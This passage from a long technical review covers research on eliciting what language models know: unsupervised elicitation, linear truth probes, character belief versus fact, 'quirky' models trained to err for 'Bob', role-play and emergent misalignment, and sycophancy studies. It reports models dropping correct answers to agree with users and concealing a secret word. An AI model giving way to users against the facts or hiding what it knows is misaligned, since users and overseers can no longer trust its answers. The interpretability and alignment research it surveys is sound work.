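| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human ratings) |

Consistency again mattered less than one might expect. Removing the count of contradictions made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But the count was essential for comparing replies, because without it the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

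Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, and strictly speaking the two theorems don't apply to it. The loss of contrast-consistent search is the same for every way of dividing up the questions, whereas mutual predictability depends on what the model can predict, so an arbitrary set of labels scores badly. But a model could easily learn to predict the label "mentions a city" from a few examples, so that label could score well. Mutual predictability therefore excludes arbitrary features but doesn't exclude any concept that the model recognises.

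In the example of 1,000 statements, 20 of which people get wrong, suppose the search has settled the labels of the other 980. Suppose also that the model would give each of the remaining labels a probability of 0.9 if all 20 followed common belief, and 0.6 if they all followed the facts. The labels for common belief then have the higher total by 20 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 8.1. If the two probabilities were swapped, the factual labels would have the higher total by the same amount. The formula treats both sets of labels the same way, so which set scores higher depends on what the model learned from human writing.

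On TruthfulQA, the method's labels matched the facts better than the common misconceptions that the questions target. This is encouraging, but the correct answers are well documented, so the labels could reflect what well-informed people think. Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method reached about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for human judges, so it can do better than the people who would otherwise supply the labels. But there is no popular belief about who wrote a particular blog post, so the task contained no strong rival to the truth.

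The method also fails on concepts that are not already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. The failure is reasonable, since the model had no information about this preference, but it confirms that the method selects whichever concept is most prominent in the model.

A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), explains this family of methods in terms of description length. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of expectations formed before seeing the task, under which the most coherent behaviour is also the one with the shortest description. It calls the procedure semi-supervised because the supervision comes from the pretraining text. On this account, a misconception common in that text can also have a short description.

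### Tests with a stronger rival

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on data where another feature is more prominent than truth. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, it used a substitute that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found the two methods about equally accurate.

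Canavan and colleagues took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. They suggest that the loss depends on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

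They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method matched it. When the prompt asked for factual accuracy, nearly all of them, including the substitute for internal coherence maximisation, still matched political leaning better. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. On a dataset of comments from news sites, every method except the substitute detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

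Combining methods helped in some cases, but nothing Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct labels to check the results against.

One of their tests is relevant to Burns's plan to recognise the model's own view by its confidence. They mixed maths solutions with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give the maths solutions scores near the extremes and the political claims scores near the middle, so that the maths solutions account for most of the variation in the scores. With every method that lacked correct labels for the task, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60 per cent of the variation, where 50 per cent would mean that the scores for both kinds of statement varied equally. If a method scores political claims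 as confidently as maths solutions, a confident answer to a question beyond human knowledge is poor evidence of what the model knows.

In the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a co-author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether interpretability could go beyond consistency by looking for differences in how a network represents its features. Such differences might distinguish a model's own view from that of a character it simulates, even when both views are perfectly consistent.

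## Truth directions of different generality in one model

Contrast-consistent search and its successors looked for truth directions without labels. With labels, researchers can train a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. If the probe fails, its direction may represent something that only coincided with truth in the training set. By 2025, such tests had led researchers to three conclusions: that a model has one truth direction, that it has two, and that it has a separate one for each task.

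### One direction, two, or one for each task

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", in the LLaMA-2 family of language models. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the model with 70 billion, both kinds separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that large models represent truth along a general direction, but conceded that they could not distinguish truth from common belief using only uncontroversial statements.

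Probes trained on plain statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

*a ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P*,

where *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t_G* points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, *t_P*, points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

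A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction *t_G + t_P*. If *t_G* and *t_P* are at right angles, a true negated statement scores *‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²* above the average, and a false one scores the same amount below it. When the two vectors are equally long, this difference is zero and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. When *t_P* is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones.

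The direction *t_G* alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in several model families and counted this as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

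Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded the opposite. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar quizzes but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared directions for science questions, school biology and questions that invite misconceptions. In two small models, every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.15, though a third model showed partial alignment.

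Some of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Marks and Tegmark asked whether a statement in the input was true, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model had answered correctly. The direction also depends on which activations are subtracted. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted activations for a question with no answer from activations for the same question with its correct answer, they got a very consistent direction, but it mostly detected the presence of an answer and was worse at picking correct answers than the model's own probabilities. Subtracting activations for wrong answers instead raised accuracy on one model from 27.6 to 66.5 per cent.

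### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that these findings are compatible. A probe trained on one dataset finds one direction that works there, and a general direction may exist even if that probe fails on another dataset. They propose that a model contains truth directions of many degrees of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one.

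To test this, they assembled five kinds of true and false statements and two sets of lies. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | What counts as truthful |
|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical and logical statements | The statement is correct |
| Fictional statements | The statement is correct within the story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical judgements | The verdict on an action matches what people generally accept |
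| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps the answer it first gave |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The statement is false, as the user expects |

For the sycophancy set, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the expert's, which it did on 8.5 per cent of questions. In the honest cases, the expert favoured the model's first answer. The reply agrees with the expert in both groups, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

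The prompt for the last set instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the domains together still did about as well on each domain as that domain's own probe.

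The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the opposite of the facts, so a direction that followed the facts whatever the prompt would score near 0. The probes scored near 0.55, which means they followed neither the facts nor the labels. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which probes likewise tracked what a model had been told to output rather than what was true.

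Because of the labels, the joint probe can do well in every domain only if it ranks true statements above false ones in most domains and reverses that order in this one, so it is not simply tracking factual truth. It may be tracking something closer to whether the model is responding as the user has reason to expect, though the experiments do not establish that.

Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which predict text, with the chat models that developers make from them through further training, called post-training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophancy and the four kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.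 The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. In the Qwen family, the separation appeared only when they penalized large probe weights much more strongly.

### Weighting the angle between probes

Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.59, between the cosine similarity of two probes and how well one did on the other's task. Ying and colleagues argue that the correlation is not higher because cosine similarity treats all dimensions of the activation space equally. Their activations had 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 200 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give the same answers.

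They therefore used a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix *Σ* of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

*cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))*.

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the test data has variance 100 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second, the cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The second entry hardly varies, so the two probes rank almost every input the same way.

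Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in a probe's AUROC in a new domain (*R²* = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent. On five kinds of simulated data, the weighted version always accounted for at least 95 per cent, but the ordinary one accounted for as little as 1 per cent.

The close fit is to be expected, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. The measure therefore describes transfer more than it explains it. But it shows that a right angle between two directions is poor evidence that they carry different information, which weakens one of the arguments for separate truths. This does not affect the evidence from the transfer failures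 that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

### Removing the general directions first

A direction that works in only one domain is hard to find when more general ones are also present, because a probe for that domain will use both kinds. Ying and colleagues dealt with this in two stages.

In the first stage, they trained a probe on all domains together, removed the part of every activation along the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this, and each round gave a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They reported five directions that remained accurate across all domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a benchmark in which a model conceals insider trading.

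They then removed directions that only some of the domains shared. In the second stage, they ran the same procedure on each domain separately, using the activations that remained. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. (The paper's counts of what came out before this stage conflict: its main text adds up to 14 directions, and captions in its appendix give 21 and 22.)

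Suppose, as a toy example, that true factual statements have the activation (1, 1, 0) and true fictional ones (1, 0, 1), with all signs reversed for false statements. The first entry separates true from false statements in both domains. Removing it leaves (0, 1, 0) for true factual statements and (0, 0, 1) for true fictional ones, so a new probe trained on the factual statements cannot separate true from false fictional ones.

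Ying and colleagues also looked for directions between these extremes. They erased all linear information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. A probe for another kind still worked perfectly on its own domain, but it now transferred to only some of the other domains. When they fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, most of the capacity went to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The fit penalises a subspace equally however many domains share it, which somewhat favours sharing.

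The evidence for the narrow end of the spectrum is therefore good. The general end is less clear, because a direction can work in every domain without being a single variable. Suppose that truth changes only the first entry for facts, only the second for fiction and only the third for sycophancy. A probe trained on one domain would perform at chance on the others. But the direction (1, 1, 1) would score every truthful case as 1 and every untruthful one as −1, and a probe trained on all three domains would find it. Finding several general directions at right angles does not rule this out, because a network with five copies of each entry would have five such directions.

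Transfer to a domain absent from the training data is better evidence of a shared variable. The five kinds of truth pass this test with one another, but the two kinds of lying fail it. When Azizian and colleagues ran a version of the test on their seven datasets, probes trained on six did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A probe trained on all seven did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes, as expected if the joint probe were only a sum.

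### Predicting and steering

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They used a smaller model, Llama-8B, and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer *a⁺* with a wrong answer *a⁻* of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of one direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

*log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)*.

The narrow directions changed this difference by +0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction changed it by −0.07, making the correct answer about 7 per cent less likely. Both effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened answers the model would have given anyway and did little to correct mistakes.

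This makes it hard to choose one direction as the model's representation of truth. Of the candidates tested, the general direction covers the human concept best, since people apply "true" to definitions, facts and stories alike. But moving activations along it made the model's factual answers slightly worse. Selecting for coverage would pick a different direction than selecting for influence on the output.

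Ying and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the test asked only factual questions, and most of the narrow directions came from factual datasets, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The narrow direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which fits this explanation. The second is that the general direction is a sum of narrow ones, and only the narrow ones influence the output.

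The second explanation cannot be quite right for the directions they tested. Their procedure removes the general direction before extracting the narrow ones, so the narrow directions are all at right angles to the general one, and no sum of them can produce it. The general direction could still be a sum of other narrow directions, which the first stage removed along with it.

Directions computed in different ways can also predict truth about equally well but differ in how strongly they steer the model. Marks and Tegmark compared probes fitted by logistic regression, which looks for the best boundary between true and false statements, with probes that use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two were about equally accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured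 the effect on the model's labels. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. For directions computed from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference between averages scored 0.77.

That gap was in the 13-billion-parameter model. It nearly closed in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. A direction that separated likely from unlikely text, regardless of truth, often classified statements badly, yet it scored 0.70 for steering in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result, which is a reason not to treat influence on the output as proof that a direction represents truth.

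Ying and colleagues also used logistic regression for their probes. A general direction computed from averages might steer better than theirs did, and the experiment would take little compute. They also tested only one model, one layer and one type of question, and the effects were small. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how large a change any disturbance produces. The fairest test of a general direction would steer on definitions, fiction and sycophancy as well as on facts. Until someone runs that test, the result is better evidence that the general direction is poor at improving factual answers than that the model doesn't use it.

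### Layer, task, instruction and context

A truth direction that looks general in one setting may not work in another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the results of Bürger and colleagues depend on the layer.

At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction *t_P* accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the general direction *t_G* for about 10 per cent. In the early layers around layer 7, probes trained on plain statements mislabelled almost all negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, *t_G* dominated and the probes handled negation well. These three stages correspond to *t_P* being longer than, equal to and shorter than *t_G* in the formula above. Poulis and colleagues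 conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing and not a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

Probe results also depend on the task. Probes could separate true from false statements about single cities in early layers, but could separate arithmetic statements only in later ones. Probes also failed to transfer to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country, and it scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained some of the information, but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

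When the prompt included a short instruction asking whether a statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. The angles come from ordinary cosines, which may exaggerate the difference, but transfer between prompts with and without the instruction also dropped sharply at some layers.

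Irrelevant context can move a statement along a truth direction, though it should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before each hypothesis and measured how a probe's probability for the hypothesis changed. For one probe on Llama2-7b, trained on examples without premises, the average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after a premise that supported the hypothesis and 0.24 after one that contradicted it. But an unrelated premise shifted the probability about 90 per cent as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters shifted it about as much as a relevant premise did. Training on examples with premises cut these figures to a little over half.

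Schouten and colleagues also shifted a larger model's representations of the premises along the direction. Making a premise look less true lowered the probability the probe assigned to hypotheses the premise supported by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability it assigned to those the premise contradicted. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions from a text, even though irrelevant text disturbs it. This experiment measured the probe's output on a later sentence, whereas the steering test on factual questions measured the model's answer.

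### Parts, copies or rivals

In this reference's terms, most of the narrow directions are parts, because they perform near chance outside their own domain. Other candidates are rivals, because outside their domain they give clear answers that are systematically wrong. One rival is the early-layer direction that reverses on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a direction might track close association, since "Beijing" is associated with "China" whether or not the sentence contains "not". The expectation-inverted probe, which scores 0.28, also looks like a rival to factual truth, though a weaker one.

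The five general directions are harder to classify. They agree across every domain in the study, so they could be copies of one variable, different sums of narrow variables, or rivals that would give different results on an untested kind of statement. As with the 20 directions that Roger found by repeated contrast-consistent search, the right angles between them don't show which explanation is correct. One test would be to compare their scores on each statement, including the statements that each gets wrong, because copies should make the same mistakes, apart from noise.

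Requiring a direction to work across domains is a sensible way to eliminate candidates. It rules out directions that track polarity, the presence of an answer or quirks of a single dataset, and it needs only labels that researchers already have. But it cannot rule out a rival that fits every domain, and the five kinds of truth in the spectrum study include few cases where a direction for common belief would fail. Ying and colleagues asked for basic, widely known facts when they generated the empirical statements. The ethical labels record what people generally accept, so a variable for common opinion fits them by definition.

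The way truth directions probably arise also gives no reason to expect them to track truth rather than belief. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, because this helped it predict what came next. In real text, a popular misconception often appears among truths that the same writers believe, so placing the misconception on the true side could help a network predict that text.

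The missing evidence is a test on statements that many people believe but researchers can show are false, such as "Bats are blind". If a general direction groups these with other false statements, it does not simply represent common belief. As with the results on TruthfulQA, though, it could still represent informed opinion.

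## What a model believes and what it takes others to believe

To predict a text about someone who is mistaken, a language model needs both the facts and the person's belief. A barista who thinks a pitcher holds oat milk will pour it for a customer who asked for oat milk, even if the pitcher holds almond milk. Training a probe on widely known facts can't separate these two variables, because people's beliefs about such facts are usually correct. Engineers who picked the variable for the person's belief would have a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the model believes.

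### Noor and the milk pitcher

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both variables in the language model Mistral-7B. They used short stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A statement about the pitcher follows the story.

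| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues gave the model each story and statement without asking it a question, and recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the text. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether the character believed it. The truth probes were accurate for many heads outside the earliest layers. The belief probes did no better than guessing for most heads, but exceeded 80 per cent accuracy for a group in the middle layers. For some heads, a single probe could also sort the examples into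 all four combinations of truth and belief.

The colour probes in Othello failed for a similar reason. Two variables, each 1 or −1, represent whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, and her belief is their product. A linear probe cannot recover that product unless the network has stored it, so an accuracy above 80 per cent suggests that the model has computed something close to it.

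To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues asked it what the character believed while adding a direction to the outputs of the most informative heads. Without steering, Mistral was right on 95 per cent of stories in which the character saw the event and 33 per cent of those in which she missed it. Steering towards "the character believes this" left accuracy on the missed-event stories almost unchanged, at 30 per cent, while steering away from "this is true" raised it to 49 per cent. The best direction came from the four-way probe and pointed towards statements that the character believes but that are false. It raised accuracy on the missed-event stories to 66 per cent but lowered accuracy on the others from 95 to 85 per cent.

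A second model, DeepSeek-7B, improved from 47 to 74 per cent on the missed-event stories but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on the others. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent, so the intervention mostly replaced one bias with another. In Mistral the same share rose from 31 to 58 per cent, which is better evidence that the direction helps the model keep the character's belief separate from the facts.

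The experiment doesn't fully support the word "self" in the paper's title. Zhu and colleagues define this perspective as that of an omniscient spectator, and its labels are the facts of the story. The model's only information about the pitcher comes from the narrator, so its own estimate matches the narrator's account in every example. A story with an unreliable narrator could separate the two, as could one that contradicts the model's training, for instance by placing Paris in Spain. The stories also state why the character is mistaken, whereas text that repeats a common misconception, such as that bats are blind, usually doesn't.

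### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In the stories where Noor misses the swap, the candidates disagree and the correct answer is known. These stories suggest choosing between two candidates by finding inputs on which they differ, labelling those inputs correctly, and keeping the candidate that is right more often. When two candidates differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a few labels are enough. If the better candidate is right on 90 per cent of disagreements, a majority over five randomly chosen cases will select it about 99 per cent of the time.

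The main testbed for this rule comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. In a set about cities, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich and in the southern if it lies west, so he puts Sydney in the northern hemisphere and New York in the southern.

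A probe trained on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These are the same for Alice but often differ for Bob, so Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

The probes' outputs usually matched the facts in the middle layers, but some matched Bob's answers instead in later layers. Mallen and colleagues wanted to avoid those later layers without using any of Bob's prompts, so they chose the earliest layer where a probe's performance above chance on its own training domain was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's.

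They scored each method by the share of a gap that it recovered:

*(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*.

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them.

A harder test is closer to the situation in the vault, where people can label only the simple cases. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Probes based on the difference between averages recovered 69 per cent, and contrast-consistent search 54 per cent. When contrast-consistent search was also trained on Bob's prompts,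 which is possible because it needs no labels, it recovered 15 per cent. Its main advantage was that a probe that worked on Alice's prompts nearly always worked on Bob's too, whereas probes trained with labels were less predictable.

These results are strong evidence that a correct answer can stay readable when the model's output is wrong. They are weaker evidence about truth and belief because this Alice, unlike the one in the consistency experiments, is always right, so "what is true" and "what Alice would say" have the same label on every question. The quirky-model experiments therefore rule out that the probe tracks the model's output, but not that it tracks the views of a well-informed speaker.

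Bob's mistakes are also simple rules that the models learned late, usually through small changes to their parameters. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the parameters, the best method's share on the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent, excluding the largest model. Varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average across methods on Mistral from 63 to 41 per cent. A misconception that a model has learned from millions of documents, in many different wordings, might be even harder to separate from the facts.

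Later work has mostly tested whether researchers can recover something a model conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to report what the first leaves out. A secret word is a useful test of concealment, but nobody holds a mistaken belief about it, so it does not help distinguish a model's representation of a fact from its representation of what someone believes.

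### A model that plays Darwin

Role-play provides cases where a model's beliefs differ from those of the character it plays, and the character's mistakes are less artificial. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements the character would have rejected. A probe for truth should give both kinds low scores, while a probe for the character's beliefs should score the first kind higher.

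Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters with a prompt, with biographical examples, by fine-tuning on 300 replies in character, and by a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training. That procedure starts from a written description of the character's outlook and also trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they examined emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics.

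They measured truth with linear probes, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They put a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, challenged the claim by saying that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model defended it. They also tested whether the model relied on the claim when it answered a related question. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

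| Training | Rise in the truth score of the false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is an imperfect comparison because its truth score comes from false claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them, while its other two figures cover 13 categories of falsehood.

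Prompts, examples and light fine-tuning changed the model's replies but barely changed its truth scores. After light fine-tuning, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so lapses in the role-play do not fully explain the withdrawals. It defended 65 per cent of the claims that the character would have accepted and that are still true today, which suggests that some variable for the facts still affected its answers during the role-play.

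The separation was incomplete, however. Playing a character lowered the scores of false statements in general, but less so for those the character would have accepted. This held for all 15 characters under both prompting and light fine-tuning. The probe is therefore somewhat sensitive to the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues object that the direction separating accepted from rejected falsehoods is almost at right angles to the truth direction. But as the work on truth directions showed, two directions at right angles can still rank statements nearly the same way.

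The scores also show that the truth probe is imperfect. After light fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43, whereas a pure truth variable would put them near 0. The fine-tuning accounts for only 0.05 of that score. Falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected scored almost as high, so past belief does not explain the high scores. The probe may be responding to how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

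More thorough training changed both the model's replies and its apparent view of the facts. After Open Character Training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Such training can also change the truth direction. In Llama, the directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on each altered model. Probes from the original model showed rises at least as large for emergent misalignment, so the new probes did not create the effect. Engineers who identify a model's own estimate would still have to recheck it after further training.

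### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy looks like an everyday case of the same conflict. A model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong one. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that Gemma-3-4B did this with 41 per cent of its correct answers when the user only expressed doubt. They trained a probe on each attention head to separate conversations where the model switched from those where it did not. Steering against the resulting directions cut the rate from 41 to 34 per cent in Gemma, and from 52 to 25 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

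They compared these directions in Gemma with "truthful" directions that earlier researchers had used to make answers more accurate. The cosine between the two averaged −0.22, whereas it would be close to −1 if giving way were simply a move from truth to falsehood. About a third of the 32 most informative heads were shared. Steering along the truthful directions made the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave way. Steering against sycophancy made the model give way less often, with little effect on accuracy.

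One interpretation is that the model's estimate of the facts stays the same while a separate mechanism makes it defer to the user. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The truthful directions came from single answers and the sycophancy directions from longer conversations, and this difference could explain part of the low cosine. The sycophancy directions could also detect disagreement on any subject without representing what the user believes.

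Matters of opinion are a useful comparison because the model has no fact to suppress. For *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected conversations in which a model either dropped a correction or abandoned a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained a probe on each kind of conversation and tested each probe on both kinds.

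| Model | Factual probe, on facts | Factual probe, on opinions | Opinion probe, on opinions | Opinion probe, on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The scores are AUROCs. In Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy share most of their representation, and their steering vectors had a cosine of 0.84. A direction that works equally well when no fact is at stake probably doesn't measure distance from the truth, so "giving way" describes it better. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and steering with the vector for the other kind had much less effect. Llama's lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 7 per cent with both vectors, each at its own strength, and 14 per cent with a single combined vector. Baez and colleagues caution that incidental differences between the sets of conversations could contribute to these results.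 Even so, "sycophancy" seems to match one variable in Gemma and two in Llama.

All this assumes that a model that gives in to a user still represents its original answer as correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest instead that the model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight. They tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions the models had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. If the models were only trying to please the user, hiding the answer from the user should have reduced the effect.

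If this explanation is right, many sycophantic answers are not disagreement cases, because the model's own estimate may have moved to match the user's claim. A perfect probe for that estimate would then give the wrong answer too. Reading a well-tested truth probe before and after the user objects would help decide between the two explanations.

It would also matter for any attempt to reduce sycophancy. On a set of questions, half of which the models had first answered incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. In open models, Shapira and colleagues found that removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to corrections from reliable sources.

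Models also make the reverse mistake of letting facts override an attributed belief. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), when a user states a belief that rests on a false claim, models often correct the claim without acknowledging that the user holds the belief. Such replies do not establish that the model lacks a variable for the belief.

### Four conditions for a belief

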